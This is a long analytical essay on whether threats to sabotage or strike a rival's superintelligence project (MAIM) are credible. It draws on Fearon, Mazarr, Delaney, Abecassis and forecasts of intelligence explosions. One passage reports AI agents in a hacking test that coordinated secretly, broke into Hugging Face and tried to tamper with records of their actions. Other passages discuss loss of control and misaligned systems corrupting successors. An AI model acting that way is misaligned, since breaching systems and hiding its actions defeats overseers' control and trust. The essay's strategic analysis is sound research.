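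The commitment problem puts a state's survival at stake only if the shift in power is nearly total. Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, and a bad peace may mean only more expensive oil or a lost province. He adds that the state would not need to attack early if it could commit itself to fight later instead of accepting worse terms. A secure nuclear arsenal gives a state some ability to make that commitment when its survival is threatened, so much again depends on whether superweapons could disable the arsenal.

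In his model, a rising state may also gain by limiting the sources of its new strength, since this can spare it an attack. Not beginning a recursion, as MAIM requires, is in effect such a limit. Another possibility in the essay is an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others, although rivals would have to be able to check that it would refuse. Neither promise would help if the builder lost control of the AI, because the builder could not then keep its word.

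### Sabotage as self-defence

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI project is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a threat is self-defence, because the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and its rival is trying to preserve some balance of power. They add that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war.

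They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence this way, but expect norms to change as officials understand the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. If norms do change, governments would find it easier to justify sabotage to their own citizens and to other states. The threat would then be more credible, because a leader who expects less condemnation has less reason to hold back. But this change is a prediction, and until it happens, most of the world will see a missile attack on a company's data centre as an attack on civilian property in peacetime.

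Hendrycks and Khoja also call the attack preemption, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term preventive sabotage. The second term is usually more accurate. A preemptive attack stops an enemy that is about to strike, while an attack on an unfinished AI project would head off a danger that might be months or years away. States accept claims of self-defence much more readily when the danger is imminent. Defenders of the attack who want to call it preemption have to argue that the last chance to stop the danger comes well before the danger itself.

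### The contrast with Quemoy

Writers on AI and war often draw on the Cold War, but none seems to have explicitly compared threats against AI projects with massive retaliation. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, comes closest. He starts from Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threatening to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because it risked so much destruction. He uses this history to argue for arms control between the United States and China, and does not ask whether a threat against an AI project would be more credible. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, prefers Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle and Schelling's account of brinkmanship. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* uses the words "massive retaliation" to describe what an attacker might suffer after striking a rival's AI infrastructure.

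MAIM's defenders could still use their own arguments to compare it with massive retaliation, partly on timing. Massive retaliation would have come after a place like Quemoy was already lost, whereas an attack on an unfinished AI project could still prevent at least some of the loss. This timing makes the threat easier to believe, though it would do so even if the stakes were smaller.

If the United States had held back and lost Quemoy, it could still have defended Formosa the following year, or taken Kaufmann's advice and paid for a larger army. Fearon observes that two rivals cannot learn to cooperate by answering each betrayal in kind if the first betrayal may permanently eliminate one of them. Defenders think a superintelligence bid puts states in that position. A state that let its rival finish might find that its missiles no longer worked and that someone else controlled its networks,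 and it might have no later chance to resist.

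## How certain is the threat to survival?

Fearon's model of preventive war shows why a state might attack before power shifts almost entirely to its rival. In a 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he considered AI ranging from current systems to superintelligence and concluded that advanced AI probably would not cause such a shift between nuclear powers. If he is right, a state with a secure arsenal would survive its rival's success, and its threat to bomb the rival's data centres would differ much less from the threat to defend Quemoy.

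### Why an arsenal is hard to disarm

Fearon agrees with Schelling that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's, and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that needed a powerful ally to survive a determined great power. Today North Korea is fairly safe from invasion, and America's far larger arsenal has not persuaded the Kim regime to stop building weapons. Fearon infers that even an enormous AI-driven economic boom would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

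To disarm such a rival, an attacker would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 steps must all succeed and each has a 99.9% chance of doing so, the whole strike has a 37% chance of success.

A real attacker would build in backups, so one broken sensor would matter less than this calculation implies. But Fearon's main objection is that nobody could know the odds of success. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run, but nobody can rehearse disarming a nuclear power, so a leader who ordered the strike would be risking cities on a simulation whose assumptions had never been checked.

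Hackers might try to disable the systems that carry launch orders. Fearon thinks this would work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. The defender could also isolate those systems more strictly from outside networks and give its officers random codes printed on paper.

A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a state can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. It could smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Superior and Baikal. Some of these measures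 would be very dangerous, but they would keep the rival's cities vulnerable.

Fearon argues that such a state would also be hard to coerce. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so it can resist demands that threaten its vital interests.

He admits that none of this would help against an AI that could control the minds of officers or leaders, but he thinks such an AI is fanciful. He also objects to debates that assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, including one's own. Defenders of MAIM can reply that people are poor judges of what a superintelligence would find difficult. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it gives the threatener little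 evidence to convince a target that its project is a mortal danger.

### Hiding and finding

The hardest part of a disarming strike may be finding the weapons. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon summarises an argument from *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by Edward Geist of RAND. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that the "sensor fusion" needed, which means combining the readings of many instruments into one picture of where the targets are, may be intractable. If so, no computer, even a quantum computer, could solve the problem in a useful time, and the defender can make it harder still by adding decoys.

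Results of this kind usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, and computers often find good approximate answers to ordinary ones. But an attacker needs more than a good approximation. If it has a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, at least one will escape about 40% of the time, and one submarine can destroy many cities. The defender can also use decoys to create hard cases on purpose.

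According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI will probably help both those trying to find weapons and those trying to hide them. It might detect a submarine from its wake or tiny changes in water temperature, but it might also splice false images into a satellite feed or steer underwater drones that imitate a submarine. The essay concludes that a decisive lead in finding weapons could be brief and hard to recognise while it lasted. This uncertainty could provoke an arms race, but it could also discourage a first strike.

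Fearon accepts that AI might weaken an arsenal without eliminating it. Suppose a rival that once expected to lose a hundred cities in retaliation now expects to lose five. The prospect of losing five cities would still deter almost any invasion. But in Fearon's auction, a rival that risks five cities can bid higher than one that risks a hundred, so the weaker state would have to give way in more disputes. Its leaders might also fear that they would soon be unable to retaliate at all. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks its deterrent is about to fail.

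But that state can instead build more submarines and decoys, as Fearon expects, although he warns that the resulting arms race would bring its own dangers. As long as rearmament can restore the arsenal, the target has reason to expect rearmament rather than an attack on its data centres. An attack becomes much more believable if partial erosion of the arsenal would happen faster than a navy can build submarines, which takes years.

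### Whether there would be a decisive moment

Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power at all. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), doubts that the danger would arrive suddenly. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", and at different times in different fields. It may achieve much less in biology or strategic decision-making, where causes interact in complex ways. Even where it brings real gains, scientists will probably need years to validate discoveries and factories to make the products. Mazarr therefore expects no single moment when one country could dominate the others.

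If he is right, a threatener again faces the problem of small places. Each advance would make the rival slightly more dangerous, but none would justify a war by itself, just as no single island did in the 1950s. A state might therefore lose its independence through a series of small advances without its threat to attack ever becoming believable.

Much depends on how quickly the steps follow one another. Rivals have time to copy, adapt and negotiate if the steps take twenty years, but steps completed in one year may look like a single event to a defence ministry that plans its purchases a decade ahead. Mazarr concedes that one sharp threshold, or leaders' belief in one, could make an attack tempting again.

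### Whether a small lead could become decisive

Two papers from September 2026 examine how fast the steps might come. One is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. It concentrates on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on further research almost immediately, while new chips can take years.

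Whether software progress would keep speeding up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, but the easy discoveries run out, so each further advance takes more work. If r is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress slows. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at the same rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates.

Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

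Other things may well hinder an explosion. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive computers. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if these experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they would. The training runs themselves can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, but that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one.

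Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how far away that level is. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration when

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better software on AI capability) > 1

They set the first term at 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each one-point gain on the index has to make a company's research about 15% more productive. They estimate the recent figure at 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. A 9% gain compounded 16 times gives a factor of about four.

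The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gains. They also cite a survey of technical workers who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would lower the 9% to about 4%. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues' r measures much the same thing as this model's first term. If that term is between 1.2 and 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold falls to between 13% and 8%, and at 8% the current 9% would already be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think the feedback is getting stronger.

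Even if AI progress accelerates, it might not produce the weapons that MAIM's defenders fear. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at others. Tracking submarines depends on real oceans and on an enemy that is trying to hide, so it is probably one of the slower tasks. But they warn that a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power. Chan and colleagues agree that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and give cyberspace as an example. But they add that slow experiments and supply chains could hold back even a superhuman AI, and that the spread of the technology could help preserve the balance of power.

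Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion very soon. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". But the feedback measured in September was still below Cunningham and colleagues' main threshold.

Estimates of America's current lead over China vary with the method. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the American government's AI testing centre judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. A month earlier, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quoted Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only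 2.7%. Both findings may be right, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

Rankings also change quickly. The Associated Press reported in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the research group Epoch AI estimated Chinese models were six to seven months behind. The article suggested that the gap might grow to nine months.

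ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models, from published ideas and from methods that others have shown to work. A country that began a recursion in secret and stopped releasing its best models would deny its rivals some of this help, so its lead could grow even before its research sped up.

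These lags are close to the six months in the earlier example, which a tenfold speed-up turned into five years of research at the old pace. However, factories and sea trials would not speed up as much as research. If the leader needed three years to build a system for tracking submarines, a follower seven months behind might well have its own superintelligence before the system was ready, unless the leader used its head start to stop the follower. Nobody has established how many months of lead are enough for domination. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

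### A danger that an arsenal does not deter

Submarines and decoys would not protect a state from an AI that had escaped its builder's control. Fearon says he has no considered view on this danger, so his argument does not address it. Mazarr expects AI accidents to cause serious harm, but he sees them as a series of separate emergencies that call for greater resilience rather than attacks on a rival.

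Chan and colleagues think that automating AI research would make loss of control more likely. People who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the skill to correct them, and a misaligned system could corrupt the training of its successors. They point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work separately on tests of hacking skill. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident is good evidence that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its systems, but much weaker evidence that a future system could destroy a country, which would require far greater abilities and a failure nobody could contain.

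### What a lower probability does to the threat

These arguments affect different parts of the formula for p, the chance that the threatener is lost if it does nothing:

p = b[ku + (1 − k)v]

Mazarr gives reasons to lower b, the chance that a particular project produces superintelligence, because he expects no single leap. Fearon gives reasons to lower u, the chance that a builder who keeps control would end the rival's independence. Neither gives much reason to lower v, the chance that an uncontrolled AI would destroy the rival. Suppose a government that accepts most of Fearon's case puts b at 0.6, k at 0.5, u at 0.2 and v at 0.8. Then p is 0.6 × (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.3.

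In the earlier survival test, p was 0.9. If the strike still has a 70% chance of ending the danger (s = 0.7) and a 40% chance of getting the attacker destroyed (c = 0.4), changing p alone gives these results:

| Chance of being lost without a strike (p) | Chance of survival if the state waits | Chance of survival if it strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 51% |
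| 0.3 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 58% |

Striking improves the threatener's chance of survival only if p, the original danger, is above about 49%. At p = 0.3, a strike reduces that danger from 30% to 9% but adds a 40% risk of ruin, so the chance of survival falls from 70% to about 55%. A threat to strike is then hard to believe, even though the threatener's survival is at stake.

If Fearon were completely right, u would be zero and the case for striking would rest on loss of control alone. With v at 0.8, the threatener would have to believe there was at least a 61% chance that its rival would build superintelligence and then lose control of it. Few published estimates are that high, and Hubinger's and Christiano's are both lower.

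Milder threats can still be credible when p is lower. With s unchanged, the highest risk of destruction worth running falls from 86% at p = 0.9 to 23% at p = 0.3 and 7% at p = 0.1. Even 7% is several times the limit in the islands example. A possible catastrophe can therefore make a threat of covert sabotage believable, because sabotage carries a small risk of war, but not a threat of a missile attack with a 40% chance of national ruin.

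Doubt also gives the threatening government a reason to delay. If it puts p at 0.3, it may see a one-in-three chance that p is really 0.9 and a two-in-three chance that there is no danger. If it could learn which was true while a strike would still work, it would strike only in the first case. Its chance of survival would then be about 81%, compared with 55% if it struck now and 70% if it never struck. A target that understands this will expect the government to wait for better evidence, and will have less reason to fear an early attack.

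## Would both sides see the danger, and see it in time?

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if a government will recognise the danger while it can still act. Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter more than its actual progress, as Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He does not expect self-improving AI before the 2030s, but a government that expected it next year might attack now. A government that thought superintelligence was a sales pitch would do nothing, even if the danger were real.

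The target has to guess what the threatener believes. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the threatener's leaders fear for their state's survival, and a 50% chance that frightened leaders would recognise a bid for superintelligence in time. The threat is then at most 20% credible, even if the target is certain that leaders who recognised the danger would act. Critics of massive retaliation doubted that Washington would act, but they assumed it would notice an invasion.

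### Commerce, defence or a bid for dominance

The people who build advanced AI may not think they are threatening anyone. A company planning a data centre sees products to sell, and its government may see protection against a hostile rival, but that rival may see the start of a bid for dominance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, explain that inspections might not settle the matter, because the same algorithms can manage a supply chain or coordinate a swarm of drones, and inspectors trying to tell the two uses apart might learn commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to give military AI distinctive hardware or markings. That could help with drones, but much less with a general research AI, which MAIM's defenders fear because it could invent many different weapons.

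Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that most people now regard training AI as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. That helps the builder claim to be the side defending the status quo. A government that is sure its own project is harmless will find it hard to believe that anyone would risk a nuclear war to stop it.

Beijing may find it easier to convince Washington that it fears an AI escaping its builders' control than that it fears American domination. Officials in Washington only have to imagine a mistake to believe the first, which some of the engineers building these systems already fear, but they have to imagine their own country as an aggressor to believe the second. A state making a threat might therefore be more convincing if it talked about loss of control, although the target would suspect a pretext if that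 state was running similar projects at home.

### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

There is little public evidence of what officials believe. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes each side's view of the other's intentions as extremely negative. This suspicion makes a rival's superintelligence more frightening, but it also makes the rival's warnings easier to dismiss as a trick to slow the leader down. In November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They evidently share some fears about AI, but the agreement does not cover superintelligence.

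Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* also discusses how the two countries' AI strategies differ. Chinese policy puts much of its emphasis on diffusion, or spreading AI through factories, public services and the rest of the economy. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that all the major American AI companies have named human-level AI or superintelligence as their goal. Leading Chinese companies talk instead about the national aim of world leadership in AI by 2030.

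Chinese leaders might not want to stop an American project even if they expected it to succeed. Mueller suggests that they might let American companies develop the technology first, steal or copy the results, and expect to put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control AI built by a private company. If so, an attack on American laboratories would destroy research they hope to copy, and Washington would have good reason to doubt a Chinese threat to attack.

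AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, according to Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* Axios reported that Washington then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The different names are only weak evidence that the two sides worry about different things, particularly as Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term "Super Intelligence". Such talks let a frightened government explain its fears privately, but the other side still has to decide whether to believe it.

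Researchers also use games to study how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants work through an American security crisis with someone playing the national security adviser. Players who thought the first country to build human-level AI would gain an advantage urged more aggressive responses. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had.

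RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduced Breakwater, a game designed to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, and how beliefs about the pace of progress affect the risks they take. Such games can test what players would do when frightened, but they are poor evidence of how frightened real leaders are, because the organisers have already told the players that something important is happening.

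### Delaney's estimates

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives numerical estimates for the main steps. He assumes the United States is building ASI and China is making the threats, though he says the roles could be reversed.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
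| If so, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three happen | About 25% |

These are Delaney's personal judgements. He expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely, but thinks officials may struggle to take talk of decisive advantages seriously. He finds the strategic case for an attack strong, but thinks leaders would find it psychologically and institutionally hard to start one. He also thinks a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, and that Americans would much rather avoid a major war.

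The 25% total would rise to 39% if each of the three estimates were ten percentage points higher, and fall to 15% if each were ten points lower. It also leaves out cases in which Washington holds back because of the threat alone, so the chance that MAIM slows American AI may be higher than 25%. Delaney recognises that Washington might choose not to race openly if it expected to be attacked and then to give in.

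His definition of losing nearly all power is broader than the loss of national survival, since it also covers the fall of the Communist Party and the loss of China's position as a great power. A country can stop being a great power and remain independent, so China may be less than 70% likely to fear for its survival in the strict sense. But leaders may take as many risks to save their regime as to save their country, and an American official who understood this would take the threat more seriously.

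The first two estimates give a 42% chance that China would attack effectively, but the threat's credibility depends on what American officials think that chance is. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might think China was bluffing. Western leaders did not conclude that Khrushchev was bluffing when he let his Berlin deadlines pass, but they could see Soviet forces growing. China would need comparable evidence, which Delaney thinks it could supply by moving gradually from small attacks to larger ones.

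### Would governments recognise the danger?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would react in time, because leaders may accept that superintelligence could one day be decisive without being sure enough about a particular project to risk war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many analysts in the American security establishment already know the arguments, and that everyone should assume Chinese analysts are equally alert.

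The reply is plausible about analysts, but the decision to order a missile strike belongs to a head of government, who would have to accept the analysts' advice over that of colleagues who thought the danger was exaggerated. The target would also have to believe that the leaders threatening it had heard this advice and been persuaded. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can work only if the key people already believe in it, and warns that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word".

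Companies make the danger harder to judge by advertising how powerful their AI will become. Mueller advises the American government not to exaggerate AI's military potential, since this could frighten a rival into attacking. But he thinks companies and individuals seeking investment have far more influence on what people expect. Their claims could make a rival's fear more plausible to American officials, or lead the rival to dismiss the whole subject as advertising.

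In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis asks why nobody has yet seen states threaten or sabotage AI projects, apart from restricting exports. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.) Governments may be keeping sabotage secret, or they may think the danger is far off. Without open threats, though, builders have little evidence of what would provoke an attack.

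### The problem of red lines

If AI advances by the small steps that Mazarr expects, a pattern strategists call salami slicing, a builder may never do anything as obvious as sending an army across a border. Abecassis gives the example of Taiwan, where the United States leaves its response deliberately uncertain, but an attack on the scale it wants to deter would be obvious. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar contrast with nuclear missiles, which a state can detect in flight.

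Hendrycks has proposed treating the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line, a limit whose crossing would provoke an attack. He expects a recursion to take months and rivals to be able to detect and disrupt it. Abecassis replies that a red line is useful only if the builder must cross it to reach the forbidden goal, and if the threatener can describe it clearly and monitor it. He thinks automated research would be very hard to monitor from abroad. A model trained for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly how good it will be, and they can add abilities after the main training.

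Abecassis also thinks this red line comes dangerously late. Once many AI systems are doing research, a rival may have very little time to respond, and some people expect the process to finish before any outsider identifies it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections leave months or years to respond.

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could observe these more easily but would find it harder to claim that their survival was at stake, since many large data centres will never produce superintelligence. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a similar difficulty, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. The interviewees were divided on whether red lines would work.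 One, a former researcher at a leading laboratory, called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly when NATO would shoot one down, but Russia would probably take more risks if it knew that NATO never would. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that threatening to attack any project that reached "AGI" would be too vague. They want governments to explain in regular talks what alarms them and, if talks fail, to use minor sabotage as a warning.

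The argument shows that a threat can be credible without a precise trigger. For ambiguity to make the target cautious, though, the target has to know what the threatener fears. A pilot who enters foreign airspace knows he is intruding, and a hacker who attacks a power station knows the owner will object, but a company that trains a slightly better model may have no idea it has alarmed a foreign government.

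According to Mueller, an explicit red line can make a threat more credible, but it can also let the target go almost up to the line without fear. Leaders dislike committing themselves so firmly, and he says that American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through over the past decade. A state that lets a rival cross one explicit line over AI may have to explain why the next line is more serious.

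### What an outsider can observe

A clear red line does little good if the threatener cannot tell when someone has crossed it. Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient ways of learning could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed with much less infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

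Arnold describes two opposite mistakes American intelligence could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think China was racing for superintelligence, which could start an unnecessary war. Or it might miss a powerful new model design until China had gained a decisive lead, which could leave a threat unused when the danger was real.

An example with invented numbers shows how difficult it would be to act on a warning. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion, and that analysts would raise the alarm in 80% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm would be right about 30% of the time. In the earlier survival test, striking was worthwhile only if the danger exceeded about 49%. The government should therefore not strike after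 one alarm, even if a real recursion would certainly destroy it.

A second alarm of the same quality would raise the chance to about 77%, but only if it came from independent evidence. Two agencies that studied the same satellite pictures would probably make the same mistake. If the target understands how weak a single warning is, it has reason to expect delay.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI breakthroughs to be fairly visible because companies have strong commercial reasons to reveal them, but warn that commercial projects could also hide military work. Arnold thinks China may find American projects easier to watch than the reverse, because American laboratories have poor security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. American officials who know this should doubt China's willingness to attack more than its ability to notice progress. A Chinese developer might reasonably doubt both America's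 willingness to attack and its ability to notice progress, although many Chinese companies release their models openly, which makes their progress easier to see.

A builder that thinks it has hidden its project, rightly or not, will feel safer from attack. Arnold warns that it may also spread false information to seem less advanced than it is. He adds that spying could increase tension, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress can also help the spy's own country catch up. The threatener could prove that it knows about a hidden project, but doing so might expose its sources and leave it unable to track the project afterward.

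Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spies. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs a convincing threat to get inspectors in, but its threat is convincing only if it can already detect dangerous work. The state could threaten unrelated targets instead, but he thinks states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

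Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a refusal to negotiate or accept transparency as strong evidence of bad intentions if the builder was also protecting its project against sabotage. A refusal is visible, unlike gradual progress inside a laboratory. But a company has ordinary reasons to keep inspectors away from its algorithms and training data, so a refusal is weaker evidence than they suggest.

### Company figures as a trigger

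Companies' own figures on how much of their research AI does might seem a better trigger, because they would relate directly to the recursion that Hendrycks wants to forbid, and rivals could read them without spying.

The share of work that AI does can be a misleading guide to how fast research is moving. Suppose AI does its part almost instantly and people do the rest at the old pace. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, twenty times at 95% and a hundred times at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when the percentage is changing least. A threat triggered at 50% would be hard to defend as a matter of survival, and a builder could avoid one triggered at 100% forever by leaving a few people to approve decisions.

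The companies would also be reporting on themselves. Those seeking investment have reason to exaggerate how much AI can do, but they would have reason to understate the figures if a foreign government treated them as grounds for an attack. They could change what counted as research, or stop publishing. Auditors might correct some of this, but the government making the threat would have to trust them.

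Even with honest reports, the two sides could disagree widely. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates are uncertain enough that a threatener could claim a company had already reached self-sustaining acceleration, while the company could reply that it was only about a quarter of the way there.

A sudden jump in the figures, or a company's decision to stop publishing them, would still be a good reason for a government to request talks or an inspection, but neither would be strong enough evidence to make a threat of immediate military attack credible.

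### Why a frightened state may keep waiting

The earlier argument for delay can apply even to a government that would rather strike than never act. Suppose its leaders see a 70% chance that the project will destroy their state if they leave it alone, and a 30% chance that it is harmless. As before, a strike has a 70% chance of ending the danger and a 40% chance of getting their state destroyed. The state has about a 47% chance of survival if it strikes now, and 30% if it never strikes.

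Now suppose the leaders can wait a year and learn the truth, with an 80% chance that a strike will still be possible. If the project is harmless, they avoid a needless war. If it is dangerous and they can still strike, they have a 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, chance of survival. Their overall chance is then

0.30 + (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.42) ≈ 0.54

Waiting gives them a 54% chance of survival, better than either alternative. If q is the chance that a strike will still be possible, the general condition for waiting to be better than striking now is

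(1 − p)c > ps(1 − c)(1 − q)

The left side (12% in the example) is the risk of being destroyed in a needless war over a harmless project. The right side (about 6%) is the chance of survival that the state loses because it may be too late to strike.

With the other figures unchanged, the best choice depends on how frightened the leaders are:

| Chance that the project is fatal | Survival if the state strikes now | Survival if it never strikes | Survival if it waits a year |
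|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 10% | 40% |
| 80% | 46% | 20% | 47% |
| 70% | 47% | 30% | 54% |
| 60% | 49% | 40% | 60% |

The leaders should strike at once only if they put the danger above about 83%. Between 49% and 83%, they would strike if this were their only chance, but they do better to wait. A target that thinks its rival's estimate is in this range can fully believe that the rival is frightened and still not expect an attack this year.

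The argument for waiting weakens if the opportunity to strike is disappearing quickly. If leaders put the danger at 70%, waiting is better only while a strike has at least a 59% chance of still being possible a year later. That chance might be much lower if Abecassis is right that a recursion could move too fast for rivals to respond. Arnold fears that each side would then feel pressure to attack before the other did. But a very fast recursion would also give leaders little evidence before the opportunity passed. If they still put the danger at 30%, they should not launch this kind of strike at all.

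Covert sabotage carries less risk than a missile attack. Suppose it has a 30% chance of ending the danger and a 5% chance of leading to the saboteur's destruction. If the danger is 70%, acting now gives the state a 48% chance of survival, compared with 46% if it waits a year. Its leaders have less reason to postpone sabotage than a missile attack, so a threat of early sabotage is easier to believe.

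The clear evidence that leaders expect next year may also fail to arrive. They then face the same choice, with the same reason to wait. In the missile example, if the truth becomes clear only after three years, and the state loses a fifth of its remaining chance to strike each year, its chance of survival is about 45%. It would have done slightly better to strike at the beginning, even though each year's delay looked sensible.

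## Would carrying out the threat save the state that made it?

People often use "retaliation" for two different kinds of attack. A state can try to stop an AI project by corrupting the AI or wrecking the computers it runs on, or it can punish the country that owns the project by destroying something else that country values. Stopping the project might save the attacker, but punishing the owner can save it only if the owner gives up the project to avoid more harm.

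Massive retaliation was a threat to punish. Nuclear attacks on Chinese cities would not have given Quemoy back to the Nationalists, and Dulles was counting on the fear of such attacks, not on their results. When a state's threat is supposed to be credible because its survival is at stake, the target will also ask whether carrying out the threat would make that state any safer.

### Why punishment comes at the wrong time

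If a state waits until its rival has built superintelligence before trying to punish it, the new AI may be able to disable the state's missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate. If the AI can't do that, the state's survival is probably not at stake, and its threat of a nuclear attack is nearly as hard to believe as the American threat over Quemoy was. Destroying the rival's cities also wouldn't help if the AI had escaped the rival's control.

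Mazarr similarly argues that under MAIM, a country that finishes its AI before anyone attacks can block the attack. This protection might not be immediate. If factories need years to turn the AI's designs into weapons, the threatened state could use that time to demand that the builder dismantle the system or face nuclear war. But this would be compellence, and few governments would expect a country to give up something so valuable that it had just won.

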